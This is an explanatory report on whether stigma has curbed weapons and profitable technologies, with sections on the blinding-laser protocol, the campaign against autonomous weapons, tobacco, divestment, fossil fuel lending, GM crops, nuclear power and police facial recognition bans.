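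Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to look just like civilian AI from the outside, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the software. They also expect armies and businesses to use AI almost everywhere, so governments would refuse to open their systems to foreign inspectors. Together, these conditions would put AI in the dead zone even if every government wanted limits.

Their data cannot test this forecast, because they left out technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers. They note that including such technologies would have made their theory look better than it deserved, since governments never tried to ban most of them and had little reason to. AI is more like these technologies than like battleships or rockets. The forecast may well be right, but it extends findings about weapons to a different kind of technology.

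One proposed way around the problem is to regulate what governments do with AI instead of which systems they own. Outsiders can often see an attack even when they cannot see the software behind it. But they can respond only after the damage is done.

### Why past weapon bans held or failed

In a study written at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre and Lamberth examined attempts since antiquity to restrict weapons. They conclude that success depends on whether governments want a ban and whether one is feasible.

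Governments want a ban when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, but its military value matters most. In 1139 Pope Innocent II forbade using crossbows against Christians, possibly because a peasant with a crossbow could kill an armoured knight. Rulers disliked the weapon but soon hired crossbowmen. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, yet the states that have them keep them for the decisive advantage they offer.

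Whether a ban can work depends on how clear its rules are, whether armies can follow them in practice, whether rivals can see violations, and how many countries must cooperate. Japan's rulers all but gave up firearms for 250 years after 1603. They had ended the country's civil wars, brought the gunsmiths together in one city and paid them salaries whether or not they made guns. One government controlled both supply and demand. The restraint ended after American warships arrived in 1853 and their crews found coastal guns that were more than 200 years old.

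Complete bans on weapons have generally lasted longer than limits on their use. Before the Second World War, governments tried to stop submarines from sinking merchant ships without warning and bombers from attacking cities. They abandoned both limits when the fighting made them inconvenient. A 1980 agreement that required armies to mark their minefields and keep mines away from civilians also failed, which led NGOs to demand a complete ban.

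Nobody can ban a dual-use technology completely, but the ban has to be complete only for the weapon. A government that renounces poison gas can keep its chemical industry, and the limits on submarines failed for reasons other than civilian use of ships. The main articles of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions forbid those weapons in all circumstances, but the definitions exempt some similar weapons. In Scharre and Lamberth's reading, the drafters understood that a total prohibition stigmatizes a weapon better than one with a list of exceptions.

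A product can be banned in war but still accepted at home. Expanding bullets flatten when they hit the body and cause larger wounds. An 1899 declaration bans their use in war, but police forces and gun owners use them routinely. Few people find this odd, because soldiers and police officers work in such different settings that people can judge them by different rules.

Scharre and Lamberth doubt that governments could ban military AI as a whole, but they think governments may be able to forbid particular uses. A pledge to fight with "no AI" would cover everything from weapons to truck maintenance, much like a late nineteenth-century pledge to fight without industry. Some bans on particular uses might have to be broader than the concern behind them. For example, if the concern were swarms of small autonomous drones, governments could prohibit all small armed drones, because an observer can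 see a drone's size but not how capable its software is.

### How governments banned blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for banning one use of a technology that was already common. By the 1990s armies used lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, communicate and train soldiers, and industry used them in manufacturing, medicine and telecommunications. Vaynman and Volpe class laser weapons as widely used but easy to recognise. A laser built to harm eyesight needs a strong, focused beam and optics that an entertainment laser lacks, and soldiers mount it where they can aim it at a target.

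Governments first discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s, in talks on the laws of war. The weapons seemed futuristic, and delegates cared more about napalm, which had already burned many people in Vietnam. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject again in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions.

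The ICRC relied on evidence about the injury instead of trying to shame governments in public. A laser can destroy eye tissue that surgeons cannot repair, and no prosthesis restores sight. The experts also expected depression and social isolation among soldiers who suddenly went blind, and the cost of supporting them would continue long after the war. Human Rights Watch and a few other NGOs joined later, but the public campaign was much smaller than the one against landmines.

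The main difficulty was intent. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, which would have made the act illegal with any device. The United States and Britain wanted to outlaw only weapons designed to blind people permanently. Their armies used lasers for many other purposes, and a rangefinder might injure someone's eyes by accident. Under the broader rule, any such injury could have led to a war crime accusation.

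Supporters of the two positions met privately, and the American view prevailed. The United States, which had once opposed any ban, adopted a national policy against using blinding lasers and helped lead the others to an agreement. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members could not agree on a landmine ban.

The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It does not cover incidental blindness from legitimate military uses of lasers, including attacks on optical equipment. Armies may also keep "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. American and British soldiers have used these at checkpoints and on patrols, and one US Navy model costs a few thousand dollars.

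The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth nonetheless report that no army has fielded the banned weapons, although many could build them. They credit the ban's narrow scope. A commander can still stop an approaching driver by dazzling him temporarily, so the army loses little by giving up permanent blinding. They also think the ban's focus on intent helped. Negotiators can seldom predict the technical details of a new weapon, but they can name the purpose they want to rule out.

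The laser protocol's narrow wording makes violations hard to prove. Under the chemical treaty, inspectors can check whether the quantity of a substance fits its stated purpose, but the laser protocol has no comparable test. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel of pointing lasers at American military pilots near a base in Djibouti. To prove a violation in a case like this, the accuser would have to show what the laser's designer intended.

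Stigma probably helped secure the ban on blinding laser weapons, since governments would not have cared about the distinction between blinding and killing unless blinding seemed especially cruel. But the stigma was attached to an injury that soldiers themselves dreaded. It did not threaten laser manufacturers, who could accept the ban without losing an important market.

### Why autonomous weapons are harder to single out

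The campaign against autonomous weapons also aims to stop a military use of a common technology before it spreads. It began among scientists, some of whom founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. The committee helped form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012. The campaign went public in 2013 and called for a complete ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, arguing that nobody should leave life-and-death decisions to a machine. It eventually included almost two hundred NGOs and won the support of more than twenty Nobel Peace Prize laureates.

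Some critics of the campaign against autonomous weapons, who also want these weapons regulated, argue that it copied the landmine model too closely. A landmine is an object that a treaty can define, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. The same drone can fly under remote control or choose its own targets, and it looks the same either way. The critics say that without a clear boundary between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, campaigners have nothing definite to condemn.

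The same critics doubt the campaign's main legal argument, which was that machines cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. That argument was strong against landmines, which never improve once buried, but it weakens as software improves. If an autonomous weapon one day makes fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier, the same argument will become a reason to use the weapon.

They would therefore base their case on human dignity, arguing that a machine that selects a person to kill treats that person as an object, even when it identifies the target correctly. They would also replace the ban on a category of weapons with a duty to keep meaningful human control over every attack. Negotiators would then no longer have to define an autonomous weapon, and armies could keep using AI for navigation or maintenance.

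A duty of this kind separates the objectionable use from the rest of the technology better than a ban on "killer robots" does, but it may be harder to enforce because control is a matter of degree. An officer who has five seconds to approve each target on a computer's list is formally in charge but may be doing little more than pressing a button. It is also harder to make people feel disgust at insufficient supervision than at a weapon with a recognisable shape.

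### Did the stigma backfire?

Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, argue that the campaign's strong language was part of the problem, though they do not dispute its ethical goals. In their account, campaigners recruited a wider and wider range of supporters and deepened the public's fear with images from science fiction, especially *The Terminator*. This made the issue prominent but gave people a distorted idea of the weapons and let opponents of a ban dismiss the subject lightly.

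Much of the distortion concerns which weapons count as autonomous. A landmine kills without a human decision at that moment, but it only responds mechanically when someone steps on it. Israel's Harpy drone can circle for hours and then attack a radar, but people decide beforehand where it will search and what signal it will look for. Solovyeva and Hynek would reserve the term "autonomous" for weapons that use AI to select human targets and attack them without further instructions. A slogan about killer robots suggests to most listeners a machine with a will of its own, which this definition does not require. Solovyeva and Hynek ask whether a calmer debate among experts, aimed at whatever minimum all sides can accept, would achieve more.

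Their case shows that strong stigma was not enough to produce a treaty. It is weaker evidence that the stigma did harm. Military interest in autonomy was growing over the same years, and any member could block a decision in the forum where governments were discussing it. Both obstacles would have remained if the campaign had chosen a less dramatic name. Opponents of cluster munitions also simplified, by likening an unexploded bomblet to a landmine, and still got a treaty. Seeking a minimum that everyone accepts also has a poor record, because it produced the weak rules on landmines that campaigners had to replace.

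Campaigners have changed their demands in response to some of these difficulties. In 2019 the campaign's proposals for a treaty included a positive duty to maintain human control. By 2021 it was describing the weapons less dramatically, as systems in which sensors and software, not a person, determine exactly what to attack, when and where. It now asks for a ban on systems that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and for rules on the rest. Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge that the definition has become more realistic but see no substantial change in the message, and the campaign has kept its name.

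### The record so far

Campaigners mainly blame the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum for the talks, for the lack of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its members, who decide by consensus, began discussing these weapons in 2014 and set up a formal group of experts that first met in 2017. A review conference in December 2021 ended without agreement to negotiate a treaty, and the experts continued to meet.

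Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later another by 166 to 3. In November 2025 the assembly's disarmament committee approved another by 156 to 5, with the United States joining Russia in voting against. These majorities are much larger than the thirty countries that backed a ban in 2020. But the resolutions only expressed concern and called for reports and further talks, so a government could vote for them without giving up any weapon.

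Austria has taken on some of the leading role that Canada played for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. It sponsored the first resolution and hosted an international conference in April 2024. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

The expert group was due to report to the convention's next review conference, in Geneva in November 2026. Its task was to draft the elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Every member, including Russia and the United States, had to consent to any decision in Geneva to negotiate a treaty. The campaign against autonomous weapons was by then more than thirteen years old with no treaty in force, whereas the landmine campaign had its treaty five years after it began.

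In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can complete an attack by themselves after jamming cuts the link to the operator, so governments can no longer say that the subject is science fiction. This removes one of the campaign's old problems but creates a bigger one, because an army that depends on this function to get past jamming has a strong reason to keep it. The campaign against blinding lasers didn't have this problem, since governments gave them up before any army relied on them.

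Supporters could still negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines. The countries that most want autonomous weapons would probably not join, and they could keep developing the software while claiming it was for remotely operated drones. Outsiders would then have to prove that no human operator had fired the weapon.

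## Has stigma ever curbed a profitable civilian technology?

Campaigners against poison gas and blinding lasers left the makers of ordinary chemicals and lasers alone, while those against tobacco, fossil fuels, genetically modified crops and nuclear power attacked products that whole industries depended on. Smoking has fallen sharply in rich countries, modified crops are rare in European fields, and several governments have closed all their reactors. But all four industries survive, and stigma was only one of several pressures on each. The clearest success was against a sterile seed that nobody had yet sold. Monsanto renounced it in 1999 and kept the rest of its business.

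### How smoking became unacceptable

According to *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009), tobacco became disreputable much later than alcohol or gambling. Most early European physicians thought it might be a medicine. The American Cancer Society was warning about smoking by 1947, but most Americans did not know it was linked to cancer until *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the Carton" in 1952. The industry responded with advertising and its own studies, which held off public disapproval for another decade. In 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress required health warnings on packets the next year and later banned cigarette advertising on radio and television.

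Smokers could still say they were risking only their own health. Research on second-hand smoke weakened that argument, and in 1986 the Surgeon General reported that exposure causes lung cancer in nonsmokers. Employers, airlines and restaurants began to send smokers outside. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 11 percent by the early 2020s.

Medical evidence started this decline but worked slowly by itself, since a third of American adults still smoked in 1980. The effect of taxes is easier to measure. In rich countries, a 10 percent rise in cigarette prices typically cuts consumption by about 4 percent. To settle lawsuits, the largest American manufacturers agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and they raised cigarette prices to cover it. The lawsuits also exposed internal documents in which the companies discussed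 risks they denied in public, which shifted some of the stigma from smokers to manufacturers.

Stigma is the hardest of these causes to isolate. In 2008, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler found signs of it in three decades of records on about 12,000 people connected with a health study in Framingham, Massachusetts. Groups of friends and relatives tended to quit smoking at about the same time, and those who kept smoking moved to the edges of their social circles. But people in the same circle often have similar incomes and education, so the same tax rise or health warning may have led them to quit together.

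The causes also strengthened one another. Once most voters did not smoke and disliked the smell, politicians could raise taxes and ban smoking indoors with little political risk, and both measures reduced smoking further. Stigma probably did more by making such laws popular than by shaming individual smokers into quitting.

Much of the burden fell on smokers, who paid higher prices and lost social standing, and who in rich countries are now disproportionately poor. Manufacturers did well. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, made an operating profit of more than $13 billion on revenue of about $38 billion in 2024. More than a billion people still use tobacco, and because many are addicted, companies can raise prices faster than they lose customers.

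Investors did little to weaken tobacco companies. Harvard sold nearly $58 million of tobacco holdings in 1990, citing the dangers of smoking and marketing aimed at teenagers. But *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) found that only about 80 of probably more than 1,000 organisations and funds had ever substantially divested from tobacco shares.

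### What happens to shares that investors avoid

Divestment means selling shares or bonds, or refusing to buy them, for moral or political reasons. It can hurt a company by raising its cost of capital, the return it must offer investors. If fewer people want the shares, their price falls. The company then raises less from each new share it sells, and projects that were barely profitable become unprofitable.

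Hong and Kacperczyk compared American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies with similar companies in less disreputable industries. Institutions held about 23 percent of the shares in the disreputable companies, against 28 percent in the others. Pension funds and universities, which have to answer to the public, avoided the disreputable companies, but mutual funds and independent investment advisers, including hedge funds, did not. The disreputable companies' shares were 15 to 20 percent cheaper relative to measures such as book value. Between 1965 and 2006, they also returned 0.26 percentage points a month more than comparable shares, or about 3 percentage points a year, after adjustment for other known influences on returns.

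That difference is a large penalty for the companies and a large reward for investors willing to own their shares. Stigma does not explain all of it, because owners of tobacco shares also risked ruinous lawsuits and may have been lucky in how these ended. Excluding tobacco companies, the difference was still 21 basis points a month. The companies adapted by borrowing more and relying less on shares, which Hong and Kacperczyk attribute to lenders being less visible than shareholders. A cigarette maker that earns more cash than it can invest has little need to sell new shares anyway.

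### How much does divestment cost a company?

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, tried to isolate the effect of ethical investors' sales. In their model, some investors refuse to hold certain companies and everyone else must be persuaded to hold more of them. A presentation by Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) reduces the result to a short formula for the extra return that shunned companies have to offer:

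extra return ≈ *m* × *d* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − *r*²)

Here *m* is the additional return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, historically about 6 percent a year. The shunned companies' share of the stock market, *d*, is 27 percent, based on the companies that a well-known ethical index leaves out. The share of wealth belonging to investors who refuse to hold shunned companies, *s*, is 2 percent. The correlation between the returns of shunned and acceptable companies, *r*, is 0.93.

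Multiplying 6 percent by 0.27, by 0.02/0.98 (about 0.0204), and by 1 minus 0.93 squared (about 0.135) gives 0.0045 percent, or 0.45 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen give 0.44, and the difference could be due to rounding. On a project costing $1 billion, investors would want about $45,000 more a year, too little for a board of directors to notice.

The same formula shows what happens as more investors join:

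| Share of wealth that refuses to invest | Extra return in basis points | Extra return on $1 billion, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.45 | $45,000 |
| 33% | 10.8 | $1.1 million |
| 50% | 21.9 | $2.2 million |
| 80% | 87.5 | $8.8 million |

The formula is an approximation, so the last row is rough. Berk and van Binsbergen think ethical investors would need to own more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect. The main reason is the high correlation between shunned and acceptable shares. An investor without moral objections takes on little extra risk by swapping one for the other, so needs only a tiny discount to do it.

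They also checked how share prices moved when companies joined or left the index. Prices rose by about 24 basis points when companies joined, too little to distinguish from chance.

This estimate is hard to reconcile with the 3 percent a year that Hong and Kacperczyk found, which is several hundred times larger. Part of the difference arises because the formula includes only the effect of investors who refuse to own the shares, whereas actual returns also reflect lawsuits, expected taxes and luck. The calculation is therefore good evidence that selling shares does little by itself, but it cannot show whether a campaign changes what governments, lenders or customers do.

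Investors who divest also give up their votes at shareholder meetings, probably to people who care less about the campaign's cause. Berk and van Binsbergen would prefer that ethical investors buy shares and vote.

### Fossil fuels and the case for stigma

The environmental group 350.org started its campaign against fossil fuel companies in 2012. It asked institutions to stop new investment in the companies immediately and sell existing holdings within five years. Its founder, Bill McKibben, hoped to challenge the industry through "moral outrage", and the campaigners modeled their effort on the boycott of apartheid South Africa.

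Ansar and colleagues studied the campaign a year later and expected the withdrawn money to have little effect. University endowments and public pension funds managed about $12 trillion, but only 2 to 5 percent of it was in oil and gas shares. Even if they sold all those shares, investors with no moral objection would buy them.

Ansar and colleagues expected much more from stigma, partly because it can lead to new laws. In almost every earlier campaign they reviewed, campaigners had successfully lobbied for restrictive legislation. If investors come to expect a carbon tax, even those who care nothing about the climate will pay less for oil shares. Ansar and colleagues expected stigma to slow fossil fuel companies down, and coal companies to suffer most, but they did not think it would threaten the companies' survival.

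This was a forecast about a very young campaign. The record of legislation only partly supports it, because public anger could have caused both the divestment and the laws. One of their examples is also doubtful. In June 2013 the Russian oil company Rosneft was worth $88 billion and ExxonMobil $407 billion, although Rosneft produced slightly more oil. They attribute the gap to the stigma of bad corporate governance, but investors had practical reasons to distrust a company controlled by the Russian state.

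Later research on share prices gives the forecast some support. Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2023), in *Voice Through Divestment*, found that divestment pledges that went viral lowered the share prices of all companies with high carbon emissions, including those whose shares the pledging institutions had not sold. Sales by those institutions cannot directly explain the fall in the shares they had not sold. Investors may have taken the pledges as a sign of growing disapproval and of stricter laws to come.

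*Divestment may burst the carbon bubble* (2019) uses a computer model in which divestment can make share prices collapse if enough investors begin to expect strong climate policy. The model leaves out the large share of reserves that belongs to governments and private owners. Divestment by a university endowment puts little pressure on a national oil company with no listed shares.

Managers have noticed a difference too. *Climate Capitalists* (Oh, Huber and Gormsen, 2025) reports that companies with low environmental impact have perceived their cost of capital as 1 percentage point lower since 2016. That is more than two hundred times the effect in the calculation above. But governments as well as investors became more worried about the climate around 2016, so we can attribute only part of the change to the campaign.

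Opponents of divestment evidently think it matters. Becht cites laws that penalise institutions for trying to divest from fossil fuels and asks why anyone would legislate against something harmless. But legislators sometimes pass laws mainly to please their supporters, so these laws are weak evidence that divestment affects the companies.

### Why banks matter more than shareholders

A company can carry on with the money it already has if its shares lose favour, but it may have to shrink if it cannot renew its loans. Lenders are also harder to replace than shareholders, because a bank learns about a borrower over many years and a new one has to start from nothing.

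Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied banks that had promised to limit or stop lending to the coal industry. These banks had provided about 60 percent of the industry's debt financing. Green and Vallee compared coal companies in the same country and year that had relied on these banks to different degrees before the promises. Companies raised 20 percent less debt a year for each standard deviation of additional reliance. Small companies and those that dealt mainly in coal were affected most, and there was little sign that other lenders or shareholders made up the shortfall.

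In 2020 Kevin Ball, the finance chief of the Australian coal producer Whitehaven, said the company's banking relationships were strong. Three years later he said coal producers were finding it harder to attract outside money.

The promises also affected power stations. Owners with more exposure were more likely to close coal plants, and the plants they kept open emitted less. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* puts the total reduction at 0.62 gigatons of carbon dioxide equivalent, down from one gigaton in the earlier draft. Even the lower figure is large for a measure that required no legislation.

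Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) found a much smaller effect when they studied banks' promises to stop financing mountaintop removal, a kind of mining that blasts away summits to reach the coal. They found that average lending and mining hardly changed, and they suspect that many banks made the promises to look greener. Banks under media pressure were more likely to cut these loans, so stigma may work through lenders only while they remain under scrutiny.

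That pressure has since weakened in the United States. The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate pact among lenders, around the start of 2025, and the alliance closed that October. World coal demand was at or near record levels that year, mainly because of China and India, whose state-owned banks had little reason to join a Western boycott. Where coal use did fall, prices explain much of the decline. Coal's share of American electricity generation fell from about 45 percent in 2010 to 16 percent in 2023, largely because gas, wind and solar power became cheaper.

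### Can shunning a company make it worse?

Hartzmark and Shue (2023), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, studied how polluters respond when capital becomes more expensive. Suppose a cement maker can keep running its old kilns, which bring in cash now, or build cleaner ones, which pay off over decades. A higher cost of capital makes distant income worth less today, so the old kilns become more attractive. A company close to bankruptcy has even less reason to plan for the long term.

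Hartzmark and Shue studied emissions data from more than 3,000 large companies between 2002 and 2020, and their results fit this account. They divided the companies into five groups by emissions per dollar of revenue. Companies in the dirtiest group emitted more per dollar when their financing costs rose. Those in the cleanest group barely changed when theirs fell, since many were insurers or banks with almost nothing to cut. The average company in the dirtiest group emitted 261 times as much per dollar as the average in the cleanest, so small changes in the dirtiest group mattered much more.

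Most of the changes in financing costs that Hartzmark and Shue studied had nothing to do with divestment. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right, divestment rarely raises those costs enough to do harm or good. Hartzmark and Shue now describe the problem more cautiously in their 2026 paper, as a "counterproductive channel" within such investment strategies.

The strength of the objection also depends on what campaigners want. Campaigners who want cleaner cement should worry about starving cement makers of money, but those who want an industry to close have less reason to. Hartzmark and Shue agree that a large enough increase in the cost of capital would drive polluters out of business, and the closed coal plants that Green and Vallee describe are an example. But a partly successful campaign could leave companies still running with less to spend on reducing harm.

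### Genetically modified crops in Europe

British supermarkets began selling tomato purée from genetically modified tomatoes in 1996. The tins were clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and for a while they sold very well. By 1999 the supermarkets had withdrawn them.

In between, campaigners had persuaded much of the European public that modified food was unnatural and possibly dangerous. Greenpeace tried to stop shipments of American soybeans, newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food", and supermarkets competed to remove modified ingredients from their own brands. The European Union approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but European farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize grown mainly in Spain and Portugal.

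Unlike the stigma against tobacco, this one did not rest on strong medical evidence. Scientific reviews have generally found approved modified crops as safe to eat as conventional ones. Europeans had other reasons for distrust. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Most early modified crops also made weeds or insects easier for farmers to control but offered shoppers no visible benefit. Shoppers gave up very little by avoiding them, as they had when they avoided apples during the Alar scare.

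Elsewhere the industry kept growing, from 1.7 million hectares of modified crops in 1996 to more than 200 million by 2023, mostly in North and South America. Even in Europe, the stigma did not extend to animal feed, where avoiding modified crops would have raised the price of pork. Europe imports large quantities of modified soy to feed its animals, and the resulting meat and milk need no label.

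Opposition to genetically modified crops lost seed companies a market, and it also harmed people who had no part in the dispute. In 2002 Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a severe food shortage, citing safety and the risk to its exports to Europe. Opposition also delayed Golden Rice, which scientists had modified to reduce vitamin A deficiency in poor countries, though technical problems delayed it too. Attitudes in Europe may be softening. In December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the bloc's strict rules on genetically modified crops.

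### The seed that Monsanto gave up

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton seed company, received a patent on a way to make plants produce sterile seeds. The company would treat seeds with a chemical just before selling them, which would set off a series of genetic changes as the plant grew. Late in the season, a toxin would kill the embryos in the new seeds. The farmer could harvest a normal crop but would have to buy seed again the next year.

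The Rural Advancement Foundation International, a small Canadian NGO, named genetically engineered seed sterility "Terminator technology". The name was memorable and the objection was easy to understand, since many poor farmers plant seed saved from the last harvest. Monsanto, then the best-known maker of modified crops, had agreed to buy Delta and Pine Land and became the main target. India's government said it would keep the seeds out. In June 1999 Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, urged Monsanto's board to give up the technology. His opinion carried weight because his foundation supported agricultural biotechnology.

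That October Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised in an open letter to Conway that the company would not commercialise sterile seeds. In 2000 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, recommended against approving them for field tests or sale, and no company has ever sold them.

Campaigners could oppose the sterile seeds without opposing the rest of the industry, although many also condemned modified crops as a whole. Monsanto could agree not to sell them because the technology was years from the market and the company had another way to protect its sales. American farmers who bought its seeds signed contracts not to save any, and it sued those who did. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled in its favour against an Indiana soybean farmer, Vernon Bowman.

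The campaign therefore kept Monsanto from using sterile seeds to stop farmers from saving seed, but the company continued to stop them through contracts. The campaign still made a difference in countries where courts seldom enforce such contracts, because sterile seeds would have worked there without court enforcement. Monsanto's promise may also have had an environmental downside, since sterile seeds could have limited the spread of modified genes to other fields.

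### Nuclear power after the accidents

Opponents of nuclear power, who condemned the risk of accidents and the waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years, had some early victories. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf but never switched it on, because voters narrowly rejected it in 1978. A partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and the disaster at Chernobyl in 1986 turned many more people against the industry, and Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in 2011, Germany shut eight reactors within months and decided to close the rest. The last three closed in April 2023.

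Electricity customers and taxpayers paid for many of these decisions. On Long Island, New York, a utility spent nearly $6 billion on the Shoreham reactor, which closed without ever operating commercially after local officials refused to approve an evacuation plan. Residents paid for it through their electricity bills for decades. In Germany, coal plants replaced part of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

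Cost is the main rival explanation for the industry's decline, which in the United States began before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Cost remains a problem even where the public supports nuclear power. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion in total, roughly twice the original estimate.

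Stigma and cost are hard to separate because fear makes reactors more expensive. Regulators demanded new safety features after each accident, sometimes in half-built plants, and lawsuits delayed construction while interest on the loans mounted. But construction costs also rose in France, despite standard designs, strong state support and weaker opposition. Stigma best explains why Germany and Italy closed working reactors that their owners had wanted to keep running. For reactors that were never built, cost is at least as good an explanation.

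The nuclear industry has been recovering since 2024. That September, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Its owner, Constellation, plans to restart it as the Crane Clean Energy Center. Belgium repealed its law phasing out nuclear power in May 2025, and the World Bank ended its long refusal to finance reactors a month later. In January 2026 the company that ran Fukushima restarted one of its other reactors for the first time since the disaster. Support for nuclear power among Americans rose from 44 percent in 2016 to 61 percent in 2025, according to Gallup.

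Going without nuclear power became harder as governments tried to cut carbon emissions, Europe lost much of its Russian gas, and data centres needed more electricity, though the accidents were no less frightening than before. The recovery is uneven, since Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. Some earlier closures are also permanent, whatever the public now thinks. In October 2025 demolition crews blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen, once one of Germany's largest nuclear plants.

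## Which uses of AI and surveillance software have already been stigmatized, and with what effect?

Software is harder to suppress than landmines or sterile seeds because anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. But since 2019 campaigners have stigmatized three uses of it: facial recognition by police, spyware that governments buy to break into phones, and "nudify" tools, which make fake sexual images of real people. Three large American companies said they would not sell facial recognition to police, but police use kept growing. The United States blacklisted the best-known spyware company, and a competitor took its place. Sexual deepfakes have been the most widely condemned, and since 2 December 2026 the European Union has prohibited AI systems that generate them.

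### Bans on facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a picture with a database of photographs, such as mugshots. Early opponents relied heavily on evidence that it made more mistakes with some people than with others. Consumer Reports cites a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in which IBM's software had an error rate of almost 35 percent for darker-skinned women and less than 1 percent for lighter-skinned men.

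In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Oakland followed that July and Boston in June 2020. By mid-2021 there were nearly 20 such bans, according to Crockford, who campaigned for them at the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts.

Most of the bans covered only city departments, and some had exceptions. Madison, Wisconsin, passed its ban in December 2020 by 17 votes to 2. *Madison City Council bans use of face surveillance technology* reports that police could still use face surveillance software to find missing children and victims of human trafficking. The police department owned no such software and relied on partners that did.

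### What IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies announced quite different concessions in a span of four days.

IBM was the first company to pull back from facial recognition. It told Congress in a letter that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling (letter in Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). The words "general purpose" left room for custom work. In 2023 journalists reported that IBM had won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometrics system that would let police and immigration officers match faces.

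Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for a year. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon said that organisations that search for trafficking victims could still use the software, and that it hoped Congress would use the year to write rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 the company extended the moratorium "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021).

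Microsoft gave up the least. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had not been selling facial recognition technology to police and would not do so until there was a national law (Michigan Public, 2020).

All three companies earned nearly all their money elsewhere, so they could afford to leave, much as Motorola could when it stopped supplying mine makers. But they had never dominated this market. When Amazon extended its moratorium, the reporter Joseph Pisani noted that most police departments bought from lesser-known firms. One of these, Clearview AI, had built its database by copying billions of photographs from websites and social media. It soon claimed more than 3,100 American agencies as users. Disapproval affected Clearview much less than Amazon because its main customers were police and it had no popular consumer brand to protect.

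### Repeals, workarounds and new bans

Some governments relaxed their restrictions within two years. Virginia all but banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 and loosened the rules in July 2022, after a rise in violent crime.

Police also found ways around the disapproval. Milwaukee police had no facial recognition software of their own but sent pictures to other agencies that did. Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, describes a hearing on 5 February 2026 at which members of the city's police oversight commission learned that the practice was continuing. Residents testified against it for more than three hours, and the department suspended all use the next day. It still thought the technology useful but said public trust was "far more valuable".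 The police union objected that the moratorium took away a tool for finding violent criminals (FOX6 Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*).

Opponents in Milwaukee could point to people whom facial recognition software had harmed. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) describes two cases from Detroit. Robert Williams spent 30 hours in jail after a false match, and police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, as she got her daughters ready for school. Detroit paid $300,000 to settle one wrongful arrest.

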